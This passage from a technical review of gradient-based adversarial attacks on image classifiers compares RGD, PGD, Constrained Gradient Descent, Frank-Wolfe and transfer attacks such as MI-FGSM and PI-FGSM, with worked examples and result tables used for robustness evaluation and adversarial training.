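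| 7 | −6 | −8 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −8 | −20 | −8 |

After two steps both pixels are at +8, and PGD has stored nothing to show that the gradient pushed A much harder than B. RGD has stored 32 for A and 10 for B. When the gradients reverse, PGD moves both pixels inwards, while RGD moves only B. Sign steps of 6 levels would also treat the two pixels alike, moving each to 6, 8, 2, −4 and then −8.

RGD leaves A where it is, which is correct if the reversal is brief. But if the reversal is permanent, A spends four steps at the wrong end and finishes the attack at 2 instead of −8. A coordinate stored at s needs (s − ε)/m steps of size m to get back to the limit. For A that is 24/6, or four steps, but if the later moves were only half a level, it would be 48, far more than a short attack has.

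The published formulas for RGD clip only to the perturbation limit, so x + δ can fall outside the valid pixel range. For example, a pixel at 0.01 with δ at −8/255 would have a value of about −0.02, which is below black. An attack on images has to clip x + δ to the feasible interval instead, both when it computes the gradient and at the end.

### Lazy and greedy projection

RGD's update is an old one in optimisation. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) calls it lazy projection, because the algorithm stores only the sum of the gradients and projects when it needs a point. Ordinary projected gradient descent is the greedy version. *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (2014) gives the lazy version essentially the same guarantee as the greedy one, but such guarantees assume a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

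The slow return is also a known problem. *Stochastic Composite Least-Squares Regression with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2017) describes how the stored point drifts far outside the allowed set, while the greedy method keeps crossing back and forth over the boundary. In *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader*, Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2025) study problems whose objective changes over time. They attribute the lazy method's difficulty to the stored sum, which can grow without limit while the projected point does not move. Their remedy, pruning, brings the two back together when necessary.

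A crude version for RGD would cap δ at 2ε. In the example, A would then have 16 stored after two steps instead of 32, and would leave the limit on the second downward step instead of the fifth. B would still leave before A, so the cap would remove only part of the difference between them. It is an open question whether a cap would make RGD stronger on real networks.

### Seven steps on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues compared RGD with both kinds of PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The last column is the average distance a pixel value moved in the seventh step, converted to brightness levels.

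| Attack | Robust accuracy, 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, sign steps | 65.51% | 52.80% | 44.89% | 43.19% | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| PGD, raw gradients | 58.74% | 50.36% | 45.58% | 44.54% | 59.1% | 1.2 |
| RGD | 55.65% | 47.58% | 43.97% | 42.88% | 70.6% | 0.4 |

RGD leads sign PGD by almost ten percentage points after one step and by 0.31 points, or 31 of the 10,000 test images, after seven. Sign PGD starts from a random point and the other two attacks start from the original image, but changing the start moved each attack's seven-step figure by less than 0.2 points.

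RGD and raw-gradient PGD both start from δ = 0, where their updates are identical for the same α. The gap of about three points between them after one step must therefore come from different step sizes. RGD's must have been larger, since it put 34.5% of the pixels at the limit, against 24.2% for raw-gradient PGD. Storing δ probably makes the larger step safe. In raw-gradient PGD, one large gradient can move a pixel from one end of its interval to the other, whatever the earlier gradients were.

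By the seventh step, RGD's pixels were barely changing. *Partially Lazy Gradient Descent for Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) explains more generally that a lazy method often moves little or not at all once the limits constrain it, because many different sums of gradients project to nearly the same point.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem for a network with one hidden layer to explain why sign steps work better than raw gradients in PGD. The theorem gives an upper bound on the rise in loss at one step, which grows with the size of the move and with the loss before and after it. They conclude that larger moves make a stronger attack. But an upper bound doesn't show that a larger move raises the loss more, and in their own measurements RGD moved the pixels less than sign PGD at every step and still left the model with lower accuracy.

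The share of pixels at the limit is a poor measure of an attack's strength because a sign step pushes every pixel with a non-zero gradient outwards, including those that hardly affect the loss. A raw-gradient step leaves such pixels near their original values, which barely weakens the attack.

### Tenths of a point

The step sizes for these results came from a grid search. The candidates for sign PGD were seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε. The candidates for RGD and raw-gradient PGD ran from 1 to above 30,000, roughly tripling each time, because raw input gradients are small and their size varies between networks. A sign step of ε/4 is a sensible first try on almost any model, but RGD has no similar default.

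Trying ten step sizes for seven steps each takes 70 gradient computations per image, the same number as 70 steps of PGD. A tester can avoid most of this computation by tuning on a few hundred images, but has to repeat the search for each new model, and probably for each new limit.

Yang and colleagues ran the same seven-step comparison on 19 combinations of network and limit across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RGD gave lower robust accuracy than sign PGD in 17 and tied in the other two. The median reduction was 0.33 percentage points, and only one exceeded a full point (1.15, on an ImageNet network).

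Against PGD with raw gradients, RGD won all 19 comparisons, by between 0.08 and 5.74 points. This is the better evidence for storing δ, since both attacks use raw gradients and had a tuned step size. It supports the conclusion that an attack using raw gradients should not clip the perturbation it stores between steps, but it doesn't show that a tester should give up sign steps.

RGD's advantage over sign PGD also shrinks with more iterations. At ε = 16/255, the gap narrows as the attacks go from 5 steps to 20. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, on 11 networks. Robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points lower than under plain Auto-PGD after those two steps, but the difference was between 0 and 0.33 points after all 100. RGD is therefore mainly useful for attacks of only a few steps, such as those used in adversarial training.

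The adversarial training results for RGD look far more impressive, but the baselines are doubtful. With five-step training attacks, a ResNet trained on PGD kept 29.32% accuracy under a ten-step PGD test, and one trained on RGD kept 44.67%. With ten-step training attacks, they kept 38.15% and 47.16%. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 45.8% under twenty steps. The five-step PGD network also had much higher clean accuracy than the RGD one (84.41% against 76.35%), which suggests that its training attack was too weak. A better step size for PGD might have closed much of the gap, and AutoAttack would have been a sounder test than ten steps of PGD.

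### A penalty instead of a clip

RGD never gives the network an input beyond the perturbation limit. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) does, but penalises leaving the limits. Its attack is mainly targeted, meaning that it tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class, so it minimises its loss.

For each coordinate, the overrun is the distance by which the current value lies outside its feasible interval, or zero if it lies inside. The attack minimises

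w · L_class + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns),

where L_class measures how far the network is from choosing the target class and w starts at 0.1. The penalty covers the perturbation limit and the valid range together, because the feasible interval includes both.

Squaring makes the pull back towards the interval proportional to the overrun. If L_class falls at a steady rate g as a pixel moves outwards, the push and the pull balance at an overrun of

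w · g / (2(1 − w)).

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and g = 0.2, the pixel ends up 2.8 brightness levels outside the range at w = 0.1. Each halving of w roughly halves that distance, to 1.3 levels, then 0.7, then 0.3. The penalty alone never brings such a pixel fully back into the range, but the remaining excess is so small that clipping it at the end can't do much damage.

The attack halves w in every iteration in which at least one coordinate's overrun exceeds a threshold, and it never raises w. The threshold itself halves every 15 iterations. If the limit ε is 8 levels and the threshold starts at 1.5ε, the threshold falls from 12 levels to about 0.19 after six halvings.

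Lin and colleagues added the threshold because the attack could otherwise get stuck with nearly all pixels inside their intervals and a few far outside. But a single pixel that stays far outside its interval can halve w for the whole image ten times in ten iterations, taking it from 0.1 to about 0.0001. Adam, which computes the steps, partly offsets this because pixels inside their intervals incur no penalty and Adam largely ignores the overall size of their gradients.

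When ε = 8/255, a run starts from noise so large that clipping leaves about 97% of mid-grey pixels at one end of their interval. The attack then takes one clipped sign step of length ε, after which it switches to Adam and stops clipping the working point. After every step, the program rounds a copy of the image to 8 bits, clips it to the feasible intervals and runs the network on it. If the network classifies the copy as the target class, the attack stops and returns the copy. Every successful image is therefore within the bounds and still classified as the target after it is saved. Lin and colleagues applied the same check to the rival attacks.

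*CGDTest* (2023) describes a different method that is also called Constrained Gradient Descent. It too turns constraints into loss terms, but the user writes the constraints as logical conditions, which don't have to limit the size of the change.

### The loss and the update

Lin and colleagues changed the classification loss as well as the handling of the limits. The usual targeted margin loss compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class. Lowering that class's score can raise another class above the target, and the two may then alternate as the top class until the iterations run out. The new loss sums the gaps between the target and every class that scores higher. If the target scores 4 and the others score 6, 5.5 and 3, the margin loss is 2 and the new loss is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so a gradient step acts on both gaps at once.

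They tested the loss separately by putting it into Auto-PGD, with 100 iterations for every attack.

| Change | More adversarial examples found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD: new loss instead of an older one | 0.5% to 12.3% | about the same |
| New loss: Constrained Gradient Descent instead of Auto-PGD | 0.3% to 1.3% | 11% to 19% less |

The percentages are relative, so if an attack succeeds on 6,000 of 10,000 images, 1% more successes means 60 more images. Most of the improvement came from the loss, which any PGD program can use while still clipping. For the update itself, the time saved may matter as much as the extra successes.

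In statistical tests, Constrained Gradient Descent was significantly better than Auto-PGD with the same loss in 11 of 16 combinations of network and limit. It beat Auto-PGD with the older losses in all 16, but in those comparisons it also had the benefit of the new loss.

The updates in Constrained Gradient Descent and Auto-PGD succeed on partly different images. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16/255, Constrained Gradient Descent broke an average of 199 images per run that Auto-PGD with the same loss missed, and missed 165 that Auto-PGD broke. The net gain of 34 images was not significant, but running both would have broken more images than either alone. On each of the seven CIFAR-10 networks at that limit, out of 10,000 images, Constrained Gradient Descent broke between 40 and 79 that none of four versions of Auto-PGD broke. Constrained Gradient Descent is therefore more useful as an addition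 to a set of attacks than as a replacement for Auto-PGD.

Robust accuracy normally refers to untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. An untargeted version with a margin loss beat Auto-PGD, run with an equivalent loss, in 28 of 35 sets of attacks at ε = 4/255, in 31 of 35 at 8/255 and in all 35 at 16/255. The average gain over the best competing attack was 0.3% to 2%. RGD also did better at large limits, perhaps because more pixels have their best value inside a wider interval.

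### Thresholds tuned for each defence

Auto-PGD needs no tuning beyond the number of iterations, whereas Lin and colleagues tuned their own attack by grid search for each defence. They tried starting thresholds from 0.5ε to 9ε, starting values of w from 0.01 to 0.5, and intervals of 5 to 30 iterations between halvings. The same starting w and interval worked best for every defence, but the best starting threshold was 1.5ε for six of the CIFAR-10 defences, 5ε for the seventh and 8ε for the ImageNet defence.

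They defend the search by arguing that a white-box attacker may choose any parameters. This is right for measuring robustness, since an adversarial example is equally valid however much tuning went into finding it. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the update is better than Auto-PGD's. A search could produce a gain of around 1% just by picking the parameters that happened to score best, particularly if the tuning and the final test used the same images, and the significance tests don't correct for this selection.

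The shared threshold weakens the objection, because the same settings worked best against six defences with different training methods. Tuning the threshold for a single network also didn't guarantee a clear improvement, since the one network with its own threshold, 5ε, showed a non-significant gain of 34 images. A fair test would fix the threshold at 1.5ε, attack networks that played no part in the search, and give Auto-PGD the same total computation.

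No independent group appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, for this attack or for RGD. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, describes RGD and repeats the original RGD paper's finding that it outperforms PGD, but adds no new measurements.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD with a constant step of ε/4 was often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD on newer CIFAR networks at ε = 8/255, with 500 iterations for each. An advantage of about 1% over Auto-PGD may therefore be no advantage over well-run PGD. The PGD program in that comparison checks for cycles. Plain PGD without momentum computes each step from its current image alone, so once it returns to an earlier image it will repeat the same loop, and the program can stop or jump elsewhere. RGD couldn't use the same stopping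 rule, because δ may have changed even when the clipped image is the same as before.

### Training images that stay outside

Images used for training don't have to come back inside the perturbation limit, because their purpose is to change the network's weights. N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues that combines strong noise with an unclipped sign step, turns an image x into

x + η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y)),

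where α = ε and η is the noise. De Jorge and colleagues regard the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping a picture, so the noisy image becomes the new centre of the attack.

Letting the attack leave the limit does not prevent catastrophic overfitting by itself, because a longer step also needs more noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to ε and a step of 1.25ε kept 49.68% accuracy under a strong PGD test at 8/255. With the same noise and a step of 1.5ε, catastrophic overfitting set in and robust accuracy fell to zero.

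Raising the training limit while still clipping didn't help either. The older method, which adds noise of up to ε and clips, had 46.08% robust accuracy when trained at 8/255 and 0% when trained at 12/255, both with a test limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, N-FGSM beat that method by 1.2 percentage points at limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and by 0.6 points at 6/255. These gains reflect the combined effect of using stronger noise and not clipping.

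The 2026 comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, in which N-FGSM collapsed on PathMNIST, also covers a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255. N-FGSM reached 49.38% clean accuracy and 15.52% under AutoAttack there, while their own method, SORA, reached 57.26% and 18.56%. Like N-FGSM, SORA doesn't clip to the perturbation limit. Its noise of up to ε and step of up to 2ε can move a pixel by 3ε, and it clips only to the valid range. Since the methods share this property, it can't explain SORA's advantage, which most likely comes from the way SORA adapts its step size to the curvature of the loss.

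## Frank-Wolfe attacks: steps that need no projection

RGD and Constrained Gradient Descent let a stored point leave the limits and deal with the excess later. The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, needs no correction because it never produces a point outside the allowed set.

### Part of the way to a corner

At a corner of the box that an L-infinity limit allows, every coordinate is at one end of its feasible interval. In each iteration, the attack picks the corner v that would be best if the loss were linear. The gradient's signs are enough to find it: vᵢ is the upper end of the interval if the gradient of coordinate i is positive, and the lower end if it is negative. The attack then moves a fraction γ (gamma) of the way there:

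xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ(vₜ − xₜ).

With γ between 0 and 1, the new point lies on the line segment between two allowed points. A box contains every such segment, so the new point is also allowed. A common rule is γ = c/(c + k), where k counts iterations from zero and c is a constant above 1. Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, uses c = 2, which gives 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Computing γ this way requires no information about the loss.

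Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels. A grey pixel can change by −8 to 8, and a dark pixel with a value of 2 can change by −2 to 8.

| k | γ | Gradient signs (grey, dark) | Corner | New changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +, − | 8, −2 | 8, −2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | +, + | 8, 8 | 8, 4.67 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −, + | −8, 8 | 0, 6.33 |

The first step has γ = 1, so it goes all the way to the corner. When the attack starts from the original image, this step is exactly FGSM, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*. A random start affects the attack only through the first gradient, because the first step discards the starting position.

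*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) shows that the result is always a weighted average of the corners chosen at each step. Here the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the grey pixel ends at 8/6 + 8/3 − 8/2 = 0. With c = 2 the weights are always in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : …, so later gradients count for more.

### Short steps towards a bound, long steps away

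Unlike PGD's sign step, which has a fixed size, a Frank-Wolfe step moves each pixel a fraction γ of the distance to the bound in the gradient's direction. If the bounds are ±8 levels, a pixel perturbed by +7 is 1 level from its upper bound and 15 from its lower one, so the same γ moves it 15 times as far down as up.

With a constant γ, a pixel with a steady gradient never reaches its bound. At γ = 0.1 it moves 65% of the way there in ten steps and 88% in twenty. The shrinking rule avoids this because its first step reaches the bound. If only the first step has the wrong sign, a grey pixel ends 4ε/(T(T + 1)) short of the correct bound, which is 0.29 levels after ten steps at ε = 8. Rounding to 8 bits removes that shortfall.

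The shrinking steps also let the attack reach more closely spaced pixel values. With c = 2, ten steps can put the grey pixel at any of 56 values spaced 0.29 levels apart, whereas ten PGD steps of ε/4 from the original image can put it at only nine values, two levels apart.

Frank-Wolfe attacks still cycle, but the drops shrink with γ, whereas a fixed sign step under clipping can repeat the same cycle indefinitely. The earlier pixel, with a limit of 8 and a peak at +7, goes to 8, −2.7, 2.7, 4.8, 5.9, 6.5, 6.9 and 7.1. It has then just passed the peak, so the ninth step moves it toward the far bound, to 4.1. It climbs for ten steps to 7.07 and drops again to 5.6. The three drops are 10.7, 3.0 and 1.4 levels. The stopping point matters a great deal in a short attack. This pixel is 0.1 levels from its peak after eight steps and 2.9 after nine.

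### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The Frank-Wolfe gap is the most that the loss could still rise within the allowed set if it were linear:

G(x) = max over allowed z of ∇L(x) · (z − x).

In a box, the gap is the sum over coordinates of the gradient's size times the distance to the bound it points toward. After the third iteration above, the grey and dark pixels are at 0 and 6.33. If their gradients are −0.02 and +0.03 per level, the grey pixel contributes 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 and the dark one 0.03 × 1.67 = 0.05, so the gap is 0.21. The next step, with γ = 2/5, should raise the loss by about 2/5 × 0.21 = 0.084.

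According to Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, the gap is zero exactly at the stationary points of the constrained problem, and the method computes it as part of each step. PGD can also compute it from the gradient it already has. A tester can use the gap to compare runs with different step sizes because its formula doesn't contain α, whereas the distance between x and clip(x + α∇L), another test for a stationary point, depends on α. The gap also stays the same if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

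The Frank-Wolfe gap helps show whether an attack has settled when its loss has levelled off. Suppose the pixel that alternates between 5 and 8 under PGD with α = 3 has loss −½(z − 7)². The loss makes no further progress, but the gap is 6 at 5 and 16 at 8, so the attack has not settled. For a concave loss, the gap is an upper bound on how far the loss is below its maximum, but the bound can be very loose. Here the loss is only 2 below its maximum at 5 and 0.5 below it at 8.

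Even that bound fails on a non-concave loss. Lacoste-Julien shows that it still holds for the best point within any convex region around x where the loss is concave, but a higher peak may lie outside that region. On the logit-pairing networks, the gap would be zero at each of the many separate peaks, including those where the network still classifies the image correctly. It is also close to zero wherever the gradient nearly vanishes, for example when a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999 and the attack uses cross-entropy. A small gap suggests that more steps from the same point won't help much, but the tester still has to try restarts and another loss.

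The convergence theorems have the same limitation, because they guarantee only that the attack approaches some stationary point, which need not have a high loss. Lacoste-Julien proves that the smallest gap seen in t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t if the attack chooses γ by line search or sets it to the gap divided by a bound on the curvature, capped at 1. Chen and colleagues prove the same rate for a version with momentum.

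### Using the gap to control training attacks

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use the gap to measure how well PGD has solved the attack problem during adversarial training. They write it as

ε‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀) · g,

where x₀ is the original image and g is the gradient at x. On a small CIFAR-10 network, they sorted adversarial examples into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with smaller gaps had higher losses and lower accuracy.

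They also trained networks on 20-step PGD attacks with different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and the gaps of their training examples were the most concentrated near zero. The losses of the training examples were almost the same at every step size, so the loss alone would not have shown which setting was better.

Their formula accounts for the perturbation limit but not the valid pixel range. If the gradient would push a black pixel below zero, the pixel can't move, but the formula still adds ε|g| to the gap. MNIST images have many black pixels, so a fully converged attack on them could appear unfinished. Measuring each pixel's distance to the ends of its feasible interval fixes this.

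Wang and colleagues found that strong attacks early in training can reduce the final robustness. Their dynamic training stops the attack on each image once its gap is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs. In tests that predate AutoAttack, a large network trained this way had 48.70% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and co-authors. The advantage was much smaller under an attack with a margin-type loss, 47.27% against 46.8%. Its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than that of the Mądry network.

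### The low distortion reported in 2018

Chen and colleagues proposed the Frank-Wolfe attack because PGD tends to produce perturbations at or near the size limit. They ran targeted attacks on normally trained networks, using 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. In the table, distortion means the average L-infinity size of the perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST, iterations | MNIST, distortion | ImageNet, iterations | ImageNet, distortion |
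|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 0.277 | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| Momentum attack of Dong and co-authors | 4.0 | 0.279 | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 3.3 | 0.256 | 4.8 | 0.019 |

All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the comparison can't show which is stronger. FGSM reached the target class on 21.5% of the MNIST images and 1.2% of the ImageNet ones.

The step size explains most of the low distortion. On ImageNet, the tuned Frank-Wolfe attack used a constant γ of 0.1 and stopped after 4.8 steps on average. After that many steps, a pixel with a steady gradient would have changed by 0.05 × (1 − 0.9^4.8), or 0.020, which is almost exactly the reported distortion. PGD used steps of 0.03, so a pixel could reach the 0.05 limit in two steps. The smallest PGD step in the search was 0.01, twice the size of the first Frank-Wolfe step. PGD with smaller steps and early stopping might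 have produced equally small perturbations.

The black-box results are more informative because the success rates differed. With gradients estimated from the model's outputs, the better of two Frank-Wolfe versions succeeded on 98.4% of the ImageNet images with about 15,100 queries per image, compared with 88.0% and 26,300 queries for a PGD-based attack. The Frank-Wolfe attack also used momentum and a step that shrank as 0.8/√t, so the gain may not come from the form of the update.

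### Frank-Wolfe adversarial training

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured the distortion from 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 networks by dividing each perturbation's L2 length by the largest L2 length that the L-infinity limit allows. This ratio was low for normally trained networks but close to 1 for adversarially trained ones.

The weighted average of corners explains the difference. If the gradient signs never change, every corner is the same and the perturbation has the full length. Each change of sign makes two corners partly cancel. After two steps, if a share s of the signs has changed, the ratio is

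√(1 − 4sγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the fraction used in the second step. At γ = 2/3, changes in 10% of the signs give a ratio of 0.95, and changes in 30% give 0.86. Networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting always had more than 30% sign changes, while more robust ones could have as few as 10%. The two-step attack could therefore detect the collapse even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time.

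Their training method measures this ratio on the first few batches of each epoch. If the average is above a threshold, it halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch. Otherwise, it adds two steps. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training attack | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step from a random start | 35.97% | 11.1 |
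| PGD, 2 steps | 44.12% | 15.3 |
| Frank-Wolfe, adaptive number of steps | 45.09% | 16.9 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 45.46% | 28.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.38% | 49.8 |

The adaptive method performs nearly as well as five-step PGD and takes 60% as long, but two-step PGD is only a point behind. The time saving comes from adjusting the number of steps, since Frank-Wolfe training with a fixed number performed about as well as PGD training and took about as long.

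### Where avoiding projection saves work

Skipping the projection saves almost no computation for a box, where projecting only means clipping. It saves more in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021), which limits the nuclear norm, the sum of the perturbation's singular values when it is treated as a matrix. Projection onto this limit requires a full singular value decomposition, while a Frank-Wolfe step needs only the two singular vectors for the largest singular value. The resulting perturbations look like blurring. It is hard to compute the best point that satisfies both this limit and the valid range, so Kazemi and colleagues ignore the valid range until the end and then clip.

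Under an L1 limit alone, each corner changes a single coordinate, so ten steps from the original image can change at most ten coordinates. Korotkova and Katrutsa (December 2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared PGD with three Frank-Wolfe attacks. The plain version uses the latest gradient, and the momentum version uses a running average of gradients. The away-step version stores the corners that make up the current point and can move away from the worst of them. Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, trace this idea to Wolfe, who proposed it in 1970 to remedy the zigzagging that slows the plain method.

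The tests covered logistic regression on MNIST and two models on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer. The table shows ResNet-56 accuracy at an L1 limit of 64/255. Without an attack, its accuracy is 94.37%.

| Attack | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Values changed after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.26% | 94.20% | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe, plain | 92.88% | 92.25% | 92.08% | 2.78 |
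| Frank-Wolfe, momentum | 92.88% | 92.23% | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Frank-Wolfe, away-step | 93.23% | 92.27% | 92.10% | 2.79 |

None of these attacks does much, because the limit is nearly 50 times smaller than the L1 limit of 12 that Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10. PGD does worst because it spreads its perturbation over almost the whole image, changing each value by an average of about 0.02 brightness levels. Saving the images in 8 bits would probably erase most of its changes. The comparison leaves out the sparser L1 attacks, SLIDE and L1-Auto-PGD, so it doesn't show that Frank-Wolfe is the better L1 attack.

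On logistic regression at an L1 limit of 0.5, one step of plain Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, and PGD lowered it to 92.64%. The vision transformer results are less reliable. The accuracies listed for ten steps of plain Frank-Wolfe are identical to those for ResNet-56 at all four limits, which looks like a copying error. After five steps at a limit of 64/255, accuracy was 97.21% with plain Frank-Wolfe, 97.23% with the momentum version and 97.28% with PGD, which is also the accuracy without an attack.

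Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that the advanced variants did worse because their perturbations were extremely sparse. This is plausible for momentum, since a running average changes slowly and can keep selecting the same pixel after another has become more influential. But on ResNet-56, the momentum version was both sparser and slightly stronger than the plain one after five steps, and it trailed by only five images in 10,000 after ten.

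After one step, the away-step attack was weaker than the plain version, although both had changed a single value, so sparsity can't explain the difference. At each of the three larger limits, accuracy under the away-step attack matches accuracy under the plain attack at half that limit, to within 0.01 points. The away-step attack was probably weaker because its first step went only halfway to the corner.

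## Step size when the target is a different model

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can build adversarial inputs on a source model and rely on them transferring to the target. Dong and colleagues explain that this often works because different models learn similar class boundaries around a given image. The attack still raises the source model's loss, but maximizing that loss is no longer the aim because only the target's output matters.

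The table shows the share of adversarial images that fooled each network. Dong and colleagues made the images on Inception-v3, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. The defended network had trained partly on adversarial images made on other networks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
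| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| Momentum attack (MI-FGSM), 10 steps | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

The basic iterative method fooled the source model every time, but its examples fooled other models less often than those made with a single step. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. In their view, many small steps lead the attack to a local maximum of the loss that only the source model has, and momentum helps it get past such maxima.

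### Why ε/T became the default

Dong and colleagues write that one can keep the perturbation within its limit by clipping it or can "simply set" α = ε/T. If the attack starts from the original image, T steps of that size cannot exceed the limit, so the perturbation needs no clipping to ε. With ε = 16 levels and ten iterations, each step is 1.6 levels. Their attack, MI-FGSM, won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, and later papers adopted its settings.

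The drawback is that sign changes between steps leave pixels short of the limit. With random signs, a pixel would typically end about 5 levels from its original value after ten steps and 3.6 after twenty, while FGSM moves it the full 16. More iterations therefore tend to make the perturbation smaller.

Dong and colleagues found that the basic iterative method transferred less well as they raised T from 1 to 10. Overfitting could explain this, but so could the smaller perturbation. They acknowledge that momentum, by keeping the direction steadier, also increases the perturbation's L2 length, which may itself help transfer.

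### Larger steps and more iterations

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared FGSM with an iterative attack on 30 pairs of ImageNet networks, using a limit of 15 levels. The iterative attack took five steps of 5 levels, which could overshoot the limit, and clipped the result. It transferred better than FGSM in 22 pairs, and the eight exceptions all went from a VGG network to a ResNet or DenseNet. The longer total distance of 25 levels may explain why these results differ from those of Dong and colleagues, but the networks were different too.

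Wu and colleagues varied the step size only for targeted attacks. They made adversarial images on three groups of networks, changing each pixel by at most ε = 20 levels, and counted how often ResNet-152 and VGG-16 ranked the chosen wrong class among their top five. The best step was about 15 levels, or 0.75ε. More iterations weakened the attack when the step was 5 levels but strengthened it when the step was large. They found that untargeted attacks did not need such large steps.

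In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) dropped the link between step size and iteration count for untargeted attacks. They set α = ε/η and T = ση, where η and σ are at least 1. Setting σ = 1 gives the usual rule, α = ε/T. With a larger σ, the steps can overshoot the ε bound and be clipped. They accept this because they expect the extra iterations to help the attack more than the clipping hurts it.

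The test used Inception-v3 as the source, a limit of 16 levels and ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16. The attack combined momentum with random image resizing and gradient smoothing. Going from 10 to 50 iterations raised the success rate on three undefended networks by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over the step sizes.

Large steps did better on those undefended networks, while small steps did better on three defended ones. On the defended networks, success with this attack eventually fell as the iterations continued. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which introduced the random resizing, had similarly found that extra iterations of its momentum version did not improve transfer to adversarially trained networks.

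Xie and colleagues suggest that an undefended target's loss surface resembles the source's, so even a coarse search finds a peak they share, whereas a defended target requires a finer search. They did not compare the surfaces to test this. Their later experiments used 50 steps of 1.6 levels, which keeps the traditional step size, but the steps add up to five times the perturbation limit.

### Passing the excess to neighbouring pixels

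Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, enlarge the step and also reuse what clipping removes. Their attack, PI-FGSM, multiplies the usual step by an amplification factor β and keeps a running total a for each pixel:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + β(ε/T) · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)).

The cut noise C is the part of this total beyond ε in either direction, with its sign. The image update is

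xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + β(ε/T) · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) + γ · sign(W ∗ C) ).

W ∗ C is the average cut noise of the surrounding pixels, excluding the pixel itself, and γ sets how much that average can change the pixel. The attack also adds this change to the running total whenever it calculates cut noise.

Suppose ε is 16 levels and T and β are both 10, so each step is 16 levels, and γ is also 16. A pixel and its eight neighbours all move up to +16 in the first step. In the second step, five neighbours have upward gradients, so their totals rise to +32 and each has 16 levels of cut noise. The centre pixel and the other three neighbours have downward gradients. The average cut noise around the centre pixel is 5 × 16/8 = 10, which is positive, so the attack pushes the pixel up by 16. This cancels the pixel's downward step, and it stays at +16 instead of returning to 0.

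The extra term therefore makes neighbouring pixels move together. Taking the sign turns every positive average into the same push, so the term doesn't preserve the amount of cut noise. If β is 1, no pixel's total can exceed the limit, so there is no cut noise to pass on.

Gao and colleagues tested the size of the push with images made on Inception-v3. The average covers eight target networks, four of them defended.

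| γ | Inception-v4 | DenseNet-161 | Defended Inception-v3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 46.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| 16 | 59.8% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 46.2% |

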